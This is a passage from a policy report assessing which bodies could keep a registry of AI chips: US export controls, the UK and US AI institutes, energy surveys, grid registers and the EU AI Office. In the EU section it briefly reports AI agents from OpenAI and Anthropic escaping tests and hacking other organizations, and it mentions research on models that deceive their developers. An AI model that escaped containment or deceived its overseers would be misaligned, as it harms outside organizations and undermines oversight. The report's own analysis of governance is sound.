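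This gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise have refused. It also gives it a reason to catch smugglers, who pay nothing, and to count legal shipments accurately. The second incentive would help a registry, but it applies only to chips bound for China. The usual cautionary example for the first incentive is the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, which collected oil royalties while it regulated the safety of offshore drilling. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the sums from chips may be small for now.

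The government can also set aside the bureau's rules in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover firms at least half owned by them. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. A president who wanted a trade deal could suspend chip inspections just as easily if only a regulation required them.

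It isn't clear how much control the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has over its own rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their rules like this. Commerce may have wanted exporters to know that the restrictions were not its idea, or the White House may have wanted the credit. In either case, officials outside BIS could probably set a registry's threshold even if BIS kept the records.

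### Smuggling and the bureau's capacity

The best test of BIS is whether controlled chips stay where it allows them to go. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The background includes Megaspeed, which Johnson describes as a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China. Senators have voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing about Nvidia chips in China.

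Huang's admission shows that chips are smuggled, but not how many. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody compares shipments with stocks to calculate how many chips are missing. BIS is hard to blame entirely, since Congress never asked it to make that comparison.

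BIS is also small for the job it already has. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before but less than the $303 million the administration requested. The reported value of the Megaspeed deals is about fifty times that budget. In 2025, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

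A domestic registry would need a different kind of workforce. Its inspectors would not need a foreign government's permission and could reach most large sites within a day, but they would have far more sites to cover. They would also have to read inventory logs and recognize hardware rather than judge whether a buyer was a front company. If Congress gave BIS the registry without a separate budget, managers would be tempted to move inspectors between the two tasks, and after a smuggling scandal they would probably take them off the domestic counts.

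### The case for BIS

BIS has advantages that a new agency would take years to acquire. It has trained investigators who can subpoena records and make arrests, and it hosts the American staff who escort international chemical weapons inspectors. Its engineers keep track of which chips exist and how fast they are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is also part of the Commerce Department.

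Export control penalties are also much stronger than those of the Defense Production Act. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) reports that willful violations can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. These penalties now apply only to breaches of export law, so Congress would have to extend them to domestic returns.

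Chipmakers also have a strong reason to answer the bureau's questions, because they need its export licenses. Britain's nuclear operators cooperated with their new accounting authority for a similar reason. The bureau has less leverage over American data centers, many of which export nothing. Good relations with industry could also lead to leniency, although *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is now emphasizing enforcement and talking to companies less.

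The strongest argument for choosing BIS is that one agency should keep both the domestic and foreign accounts. The number of chips made should equal the total in American data centers, abroad, in transit, in warehouses and scrapped. A keeper with only the domestic figures could not tell whether 5,000 missing chips were in an unregistered building in Nevada or had left the country. BIS has the best access to the foreign figures, and sharing them with another agency could be slow because export licensing files contain trade secrets.

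If Congress copied the nuclear division of labor, BIS could keep the ledger of sales and exports while an inspectorate outside Commerce handled the domestic sites, and the two sets of records could still be joined. BIS could help trace a chip to its last known buyer, but officials responsible for AI exports could not decide which American sites to leave uncounted.

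## AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, often before companies release them. The staff know more about AI than most officials do, so either institute could plausibly keep a compute registry. But both answer to ministers who also promote AI, and companies work with them voluntarily.

### Two institutes without a statute

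The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing what it learned. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

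In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The government expected Britain's nuclear accounting system to cost slightly less than that over ten years, so an organization of this size could afford a registry. But the institute's money pays for researchers who test models, and few of them would have taken a job recording the serial numbers of hardware.

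The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory part of the Commerce Department, and had a budget of $10 million in March 2024. It survived the revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing and voluntary standards. Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That task would be a poor fit for the keeper of a registry, because foreign governments might one day have to rely on the registry's count.

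Neither Parliament nor Congress passed a law to create these institutes, which get access to models by agreement with developers. The American institute signed agreements in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to cooperate, but a minister told the House of Commons in May 2026 that it had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief.

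### Growth zones and model tests under one minister

Until July 2026 the British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also trying to get data centers built. In 2025 the department planned to increase publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. It also forecast that the country would need at least six gigawatts of AI data center capacity by then, roughly enough for four million H100s after allowing for cooling. Government policy also includes AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and help connecting to the electricity grid, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

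A registry inside that department would have answered to the same minister as the growth zones.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department that July, during his first week in office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, says this scattered technology policy across government. The institute, AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce at the center of government is supposed to find opportunities for growth.

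The institute gained the high standing that the IAEA recommends for a nuclear authority, but the promoters of AI moved with it. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This overlap probably helps security concerns reach the people who write AI strategy, but it would be hard to defend to a foreign government in a registry's keeper.

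The institute also has no statutory duty to report to Parliament. In a September letter to its director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply. The date the institute then offered fell in a recess, when the committee's members would be away.

### What the cyber bill would register

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Britain has come to a legal register of data centers. It extends the 2018 regulations on the security of essential services, such as water and electricity, to data centers above a certain size. The version the government introduced in November 2025 set two thresholds, measured by the power available for computing equipment. Both can be converted to numbers of H100s using the earlier estimate that 16 H100s need about 20 kilowatts.

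| Type of data center | Threshold | Approximate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Run for other companies | 1 megawatt | 800 H100s |
| Run only for the owner's own use | 10 megawatts | 8,000 H100s |

An AI company could therefore keep 7,000 H100s in its own building without registering, while a landlord with room for 800 would have to register. The difference makes some sense for cybersecurity, since an attack on a shared building could disrupt many customers, but it would leave a serious gap in a compute registry.

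The bill made the technology secretary and Ofcom, the communications regulator, joint regulators of data centers. Under the 2018 regulations, an operator that crosses a threshold has three months to notify its regulator. Inspectors may enter business premises at any reasonable time, copy documents and examine equipment. Parliament granted these substantial powers for checking cybersecurity, so using them to count chips would invite a legal challenge.

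The bill also did not require operators to report how many chips they have. It placed the duties on whoever runs the building, so a start-up with 2,000 H100s in a rented hall would have nothing to file. Parliament could fix both problems by requiring a yearly return of chips by type and tenant. Ofcom would then have a usable list of the large sites, but the list would still omit the thousands of possible sites with between 16 and 800 H100s.

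The bill has moved slowly. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that it had been in development for more than five years, and that a House of Lords committee wanted a wider scope and better-resourced regulators. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation.

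The government added AI to the bill late. In October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It also proposed to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That limit is reasonable for records of security weaknesses, but if it also applied to a chip count, Britain could not share the count with China, one of the countries a compute treaty would most need to include.

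### The debate over an AI bill

Two parliamentary committees asked for broader legislation in autumn 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by one of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on September 14, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. A regulator built for those purposes would not automatically have a reason to track how many chips a site holds.

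The second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is more relevant to a registry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had struggled to get a meeting with the AI Security Institute, published it on November 18. The report identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

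The British government has not committed to a bill. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for answering the September report passed without any commitments. On November 30 Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a compact on oversight and independent checks. He indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

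There is a good argument for this order for models. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading ones, so a British law alone would have limited reach. The argument doesn't apply to chips in British data centers, which British inspectors could reach whatever other countries agree. The opening inventory would probably take a year or more, which is another reason not to wait. A government that wants independent checks in an international compact would also be more persuasive if it had already tried them at home.

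### What outsiders can see by consent

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their offices in autumn 2026. The assessors study models and safety practices rather than count chips, but the terms of their access give some idea of what a registry's inspectors could expect if they needed a company's permission.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still remove information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR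 had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR and three other organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has an agreed scope and a time limit. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, have four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

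Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than he had pledged. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the pledge but credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily.

The table sets these terms beside the position of an ONR inspector at a British nuclear site.

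| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | ONR at a nuclear site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the visitors see | Anthropic, which has granted broad access | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | The inspector, within legal limits |
| Who can redact a report | Anthropic | OpenAI | ONR, not the operator |
| Who can hold up a report | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay | ONR, not the operator |
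| What happens if the company refuses access | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | The operator may face prosecution |

Limits on what inspectors may see would damage a registry more than limits on what they may publish. METR could reach a conclusion because it saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, though readers cannot fully check that conclusion. A registry could work similarly, with inspectors counting every rack but publishing only national totals. Anthropic cites compute information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

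A narrow scope is harder to work around. Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. A chip inspector with the same right could tell the public that the operator had closed two of five halls to inspection, but the chips in those halls would still be uncounted.

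### Would inspection powers cost the institute its access?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute independent of its department but not turning it into a regulator, because regulating would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the AI Security Institute to become a regulator with enforcement powers. ControlAI's proposal calls this regulator independent but would have left it under the technology department, which ran the growth zones.

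The Tony Blair Institute's concern is realistic. To test a model well, researchers need more than a copy of it. They also need engineers who will explain odd results, provide versions without the usual safeguards and mention problems that nobody asked about. A statute can compel a company to hand over a model, but it can't do much to make the staff candid, and lawyers will want to attend every meeting if the findings could lead to a fine. The British institute has more to lose than its American counterpart because most of the companies it depends on have their headquarters abroad.

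But voluntary cooperation may be enough for research and still be useless for a count. A test of one company's model is valuable even if another company refuses to take part. Suppose, though, that 190 of Britain's 200 known data center operators voluntarily reported a total of 300,000 H100s. The ten that declined might hold a total of 5,000 chips or 100,000, and the registry's keeper would have no way to tell. Operators with something to hide are also the least likely to volunteer.

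The institute's good relations would not help much to count compute, because it deals mainly with a small number of AI developers and a registry would need information from landlords, cloud companies, banks and universities. Most of these get nothing from the institute now and would have little reason to answer its requests for information.

So the power to inspect should probably go to a body other than the AI Security Institute, such as Ofcom, which will already have a list of large data centers if the cyber bill becomes law. The institute could still advise that body on conversion factors between chips, or on whether a company could have trained a given model with the hardware it declared. This would protect the institute's research better than giving it inspection powers, but not completely. Its staff might learn during a test that a developer had used thousands of unregistered chips,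 and would then have to choose between telling the inspectors and keeping the developer's trust. Parliament should make that choice in advance by requiring the institute to report unregistered chips above a stated number, and the institute should put the rule in every access agreement it signs.

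## Energy agencies that count data centers

Energy agencies are closer to having a working census of data centers than any body responsible for AI. They need one because a large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and grid planners have to account for that demand. But the agencies measure power use rather than count chips. The most complete American survey would also fall under a law that forbids officials to use a company's answers against it.

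### A survey of every site above one megawatt

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one. The pilots could test the survey questions but not produce a count of data centers, because a company with ten sites could report on just one.

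In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, cooling and "server metrics". It planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. It would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, enough for about 800 H100s. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, at a cost of $1,158,268. That is about $830 per respondent, less than 3 percent of the 2025 price of one H100. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA wants to run the survey later that year.

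EIA counts a marked-off part of a building as a data center. It also counts a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A chip registry could use both rules to cover rented halls and make it harder to split a site to stay below the threshold.

EIA has not settled whether its data center survey will be mandatory, and Voltgrid News found nothing about this in the Federal Register notice. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in major energy consumption. But the notice makes the survey part of EIA's statistics on commercial energy use, and EIA's existing survey of commercial buildings is voluntary for their owners. A mandatory survey still seems more likely, given what EIA told Warren in April.

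EIA has good reason to follow the normal procedure. In early 2024 it used an emergency approval, which skipped the usual comment period, to try to make 82 cryptocurrency mining companies report their electricity use. A trade group and one of the companies sued, a federal judge in Texas temporarily halted the survey, and EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. A chip registry that skipped the comment period could lose its first inventory data in the same way.

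### Free to publish, but not to ask

The Energy Department promotes AI as well as nuclear power. In July 2025, for example, it chose four of its own sites to host AI data centers. But under the 1977 law that created the department, the administrator of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) can collect and analyze data without anyone else's approval in the department. The administrator can also publish statistical reports without the approval of any other federal official, so an energy secretary who disliked a figure could not legally stop its release. EIA prints a notice of this independence in its reports, including the *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026).

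This is stronger protection for a published number than BIS or either AI institute has. But the president can fire the administrator at will, and the agency's resources aren't protected either. More than 100 of EIA's roughly 350 staff left during the administration's cuts in 2025, and the agency skipped that year's international energy forecast.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, EIA also needs approval from the White House budget office for each survey, and the government cannot penalize a company for ignoring an unapproved form. The White House could therefore prevent EIA from asking companies how many AI chips they have, even though it could not change EIA's count. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the required questions in the registry's statute.

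### Why the answers can't support enforcement

EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The act limits their use to statistical purposes, such as describing a group of companies without identifying any of them, and excludes regulatory and law enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent. An employee who willfully discloses a company's answers to someone not entitled to them faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

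Suppose a company's answers to EIA implied that it had 6,000 H100s, but it reported only 4,000 to a chip registry. EIA staff could not tell the registry, nor could they give the form to BIS, a prosecutor or a foreign inspector unless the company consented. A compute treaty would probably need Congress to write an exception to this confidentiality rule. Congress lifted census confidentiality in a 1942 wartime law, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. That history helps explain why statisticians defend the rule so firmly.

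The restriction probably makes the answers more accurate, since a company with unregistered chips has little reason to lie to an agency that can't report it. A registry could still use the published totals. If EIA reported 1,500 megawatts of computing capacity in Ohio and the registry's Ohio sites added up to 1,300, the registry's keeper would know it was missing room for as many as 160,000 H100s, but not where to look for it. The keeper could also send EIA its list of sites, and EIA could probably publish how much capacity the list was missing without naming anyone. EIA would have to withhold the figure in a state with only one or two operators, because the total would reveal their answers.

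EIA could also keep a chip registry, but it would need a second survey with a separate form and different rules. The 2018 act lets a statistical agency collect data for other purposes if it has legal authority and warns respondents beforehand. On some petroleum surveys, EIA already tells companies that other agencies may use their answers for regulation or law enforcement. A second survey might, however, make respondents doubt the promise on the first one.

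### Grid registers of large customers

Electricity regulators want to know about data centers because many of them disconnecting at once can destabilize the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which left the grid with far more electricity than it needed.

Two organizations share the job of preventing this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity. Its commissioners have probably lost their protection from removal since *Slaughter*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision. In July 2026, FERC (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file standards for "computational loads" and criteria for deciding which companies must register.

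NERC raised its threshold while drafting its rules. The April draft covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more, with at least 1 megawatt of computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). By October the proposed rules applied only from 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). If each H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the threshold rose from about 13,000 H100s to 33,000. The higher threshold may be sensible for protecting the grid, but it shows how much a register can shrink between draft and filing. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026), and FERC still has to approve it.

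Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) explains that the August draft also replaced a single registration with separate ones for owners and operators, which would suit rented data centers. But the criteria in NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) are physical and electrical, so they would not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster with the same grid connection.

Unlike EIA, NERC collects information to enforce rules. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warns data center companies that registering exposes them to a substantial risk of FERC enforcement. Fines for breaking reliability standards can exceed $1 million a day. Federal law requires energy officials to develop protocols for sharing sensitive grid information with Canada and Mexico. This is a better model for showing records to foreign inspectors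 than anything in the statistics law. However, NERC's auditors would have no reason to open a server rack, because the standards concern how the site behaves on the grid.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states including Virginia, wanted a register that it could use to cut off customers. The register would have recorded the location, service area and power supply of each new customer of at least 50 megawatts, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. From June 2027, customers without their own generation could have lost power before others in a shortage. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity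 customers*, reports that the tracking part of the plan survived. A federal body may therefore find it easier to get authority to list data centers than to control them.

These registers also have to separate real projects from speculative ones, because developers often ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. Texas alone had requests for 438 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, enough for almost 300 million H100s. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the Energy Department urged PJM to continuously track whether projects open or are delayed, reduced or canceled. A chip registry would need the same follow-up if operators had to declare large sites before the chips arrived.

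### What Congress has done so far

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, should give EIA another source of data. 商傳媒 reports that the law requires EIA to add computational load sites to Form 861, an annual survey that electric utilities must complete. The act is a permitting law that also makes data centers pay the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

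Form 861 has two advantages over the new survey. The utility that meters the electricity fills it in, rather than a company that might be hiding chips, and EIA already publishes most of the answers by utility. If the revised form listed each site, it could become the best public starting point for a registry, but if it only added a total for each utility, it would show roughly where the sites are. The new law gives operators a reason to avoid being classified as computational loads, because that classification now costs them money.

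A House bill by Democrats Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán would make much more information public. Operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish the reports except for confidential business information. If a report were more than six months late, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and how late the report was. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the bill sets no dollar amount for the penalty and provides no extra money.

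The bill covers connected groups of facilities and applies only to sites used for AI, so operators would have to declare what their buildings are for. It does not require them to report how many chips they have. It will expire when this Congress ends in January, but Democrats will then control the House and could reintroduce it.

### The European database

The European Union already has a data center database, with a lower threshold than any of the American proposals. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, a data center must report each year if its installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 400 H100s. Sites used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission, which runs the database, also plans to triple the EU's data center capacity.

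Operators report the site's name, owner, operator and location, its floor area and computing power demand, and its use of electricity, water and renewable energy. They also report waste heat, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The form has no field for the number or type of AI chips. The closest measure is server capacity, but it comes from efficiency rules written mainly for conventional servers.

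About 770 data centers reported in the first round in 2024, about 36 percent of the number the Commission expected, even though the form required nothing as sensitive as chip serial numbers. Compliance may have improved since then, but enforcement is uneven because national governments decide the penalties.

The Commission and national governments must keep the records of individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals. Officials can still identify which sites reported, whereas an American chip registry could not get that information from EIA. A foreign inspector would have no right to see the records.

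| Register | Threshold | Approximate H100s | Who would see individual sites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's Form 872 | 1 megawatt of computing | 800 | EIA, for statistics only | Proposed |
| NERC registration | 50 megawatts | 33,000 | NERC and FERC | Awaiting FERC |
| PJM register | 50 megawatts | 33,000 | PJM and its utilities | FERC has allowed it |
| Beyer–Barragán reports | Above 50 megawatts | 33,000 | The public, with exceptions | Bill |
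| EU database | 500 kilowatts of computing | 400 | The Commission and national governments | In use since 2024 |

### Why megawatts don't give a chip count

To estimate the number of AI chips from a site's electricity use, an analyst would calculate:

chips = average site power × share used by AI servers ÷ (cooling factor × average power per chip)

The cooling factor is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. The power per chip includes the chip's share of its server. Suppose a site uses 105,120 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 12 megawatts, and has a cooling factor of 1.2. That leaves 10 megawatts for computing, which could mean any of the following:

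| What the site contains | AI chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at full power | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| H100s averaging 70 percent of full power | 11,400 | 11,400 |
| H100s at full power, sharing the electricity equally with ordinary servers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia's newer GB200 racks at full power | 5,500 | 13,800 |
| Ordinary web servers only | 0 | 0 |

The electricity bill is the same in all five cases. Asking operators for the number and model of their chips would solve most of the problem, and an operator that knows its floor area can probably answer.

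Estimating electricity use from equipment works much better than estimating equipment from electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national data center electricity use from equipment shipments, the typical consumption of each device and simulations of cooling systems. It projects that data centers could use 11.8 percent of American electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. A registry could apply the same method to a single building by calculating how much power the declared chips should need and comparing that with the meter reading.

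### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

Suppose an operator registers 1,000 H100s at a site with no other large equipment. Including cooling, they should need at most about 1.5 megawatts. If the utility's records show the site drawing a steady 4.5 megawatts, the extra 3 megawatts could be supplying 2,000 undeclared H100s. It could also be going to ordinary servers or very inefficient cooling, which would be innocent, but the discrepancy would justify a visit.

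The same check can find a building that isn't on the register. A warehouse normally uses more power during working hours, so one that draws 3 megawatts day and night is worth investigating, though it could be a cold store or a bitcoin mine. American police have long used electricity records in a similar way to find indoor cannabis farms.

An operator can avoid the utility's meter by generating its own power, but generators are hard to hide. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. This data center was already known, but the same technique would work on an undeclared one. EIA's questions about on-site generation would help too, if the answers weren't confidential.

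Energy agencies' counts would miss small clusters. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, which would be hard to notice in an office building or a university laboratory. The registry's keeper should have a legal right to utilities' records for every customer that draws at least several hundred kilowatts around the clock. To find much smaller clusters, it would have to start from chip sales.

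## The European Commission as promoter and supervisor of AI

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers that refuse to answer its questions. It also knows which sites have reported to the EU's data center energy database. It is closer to being a registry body than either AI safety institute, judged only on its powers. But its questions concern AI models rather than hardware, and the department that asks them also wants to triple Europe's data center capacity.

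### One department for both jobs

The AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It opened in 2024 inside DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines the office as a function of the Commission, so it isn't a separate agency.

The office began with five units, which covered regulation, safety, research, innovation policy and beneficial uses of AI. It still supervises AI as well as promoting it. At a November meeting, it updated outside advisers on both enforcement and innovation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

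Other parts of DG CNECT promote cloud computing and AI factories, publicly funded centers that give companies and researchers access to AI chips. The Commission has also planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. A registry run by DG CNECT would therefore cover hardware that EU money had helped buy, much as the US Energy Department keeps accounts of its own nuclear material. One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both supervision and expansion.

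### What the AI Office can demand

The office's main powers over general-purpose models come from four articles of the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as escalating steps.

Under Article 91, the office can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code. Article 93 covers corrective measures, from reducing a risk to withdrawing the model from the market. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make promises the developer makes in it legally binding.

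Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or withholding a model, without having to prove that the model itself broke the rules. The 3 percent limit applies to these violations too. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for them, but those figures come from a different article, on misleading national authorities.

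A registry should copy this heavy penalty for silence rather than Japan's token fine.

### From questions to possible proceedings

The Commission prefers talks to fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Commission's new powers also don't yet cover every model, since developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

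The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests over the summer and hacked other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of December 6, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

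After four months, the office had publicly used only the first of its powers. That isn't unusually slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case about four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms and issued its first fine two years later.

The Commission may also have trouble winning these cases. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. A duty to register chips would avoid this problem because it would apply once the hardware arrived, whatever the owner planned to do with it.

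Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research and adoption. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center already has that many people for nuclear accounting alone. If the AI Office took on a chip registry, it would need inspectors in addition to those 160 people.

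### Models rather than machines

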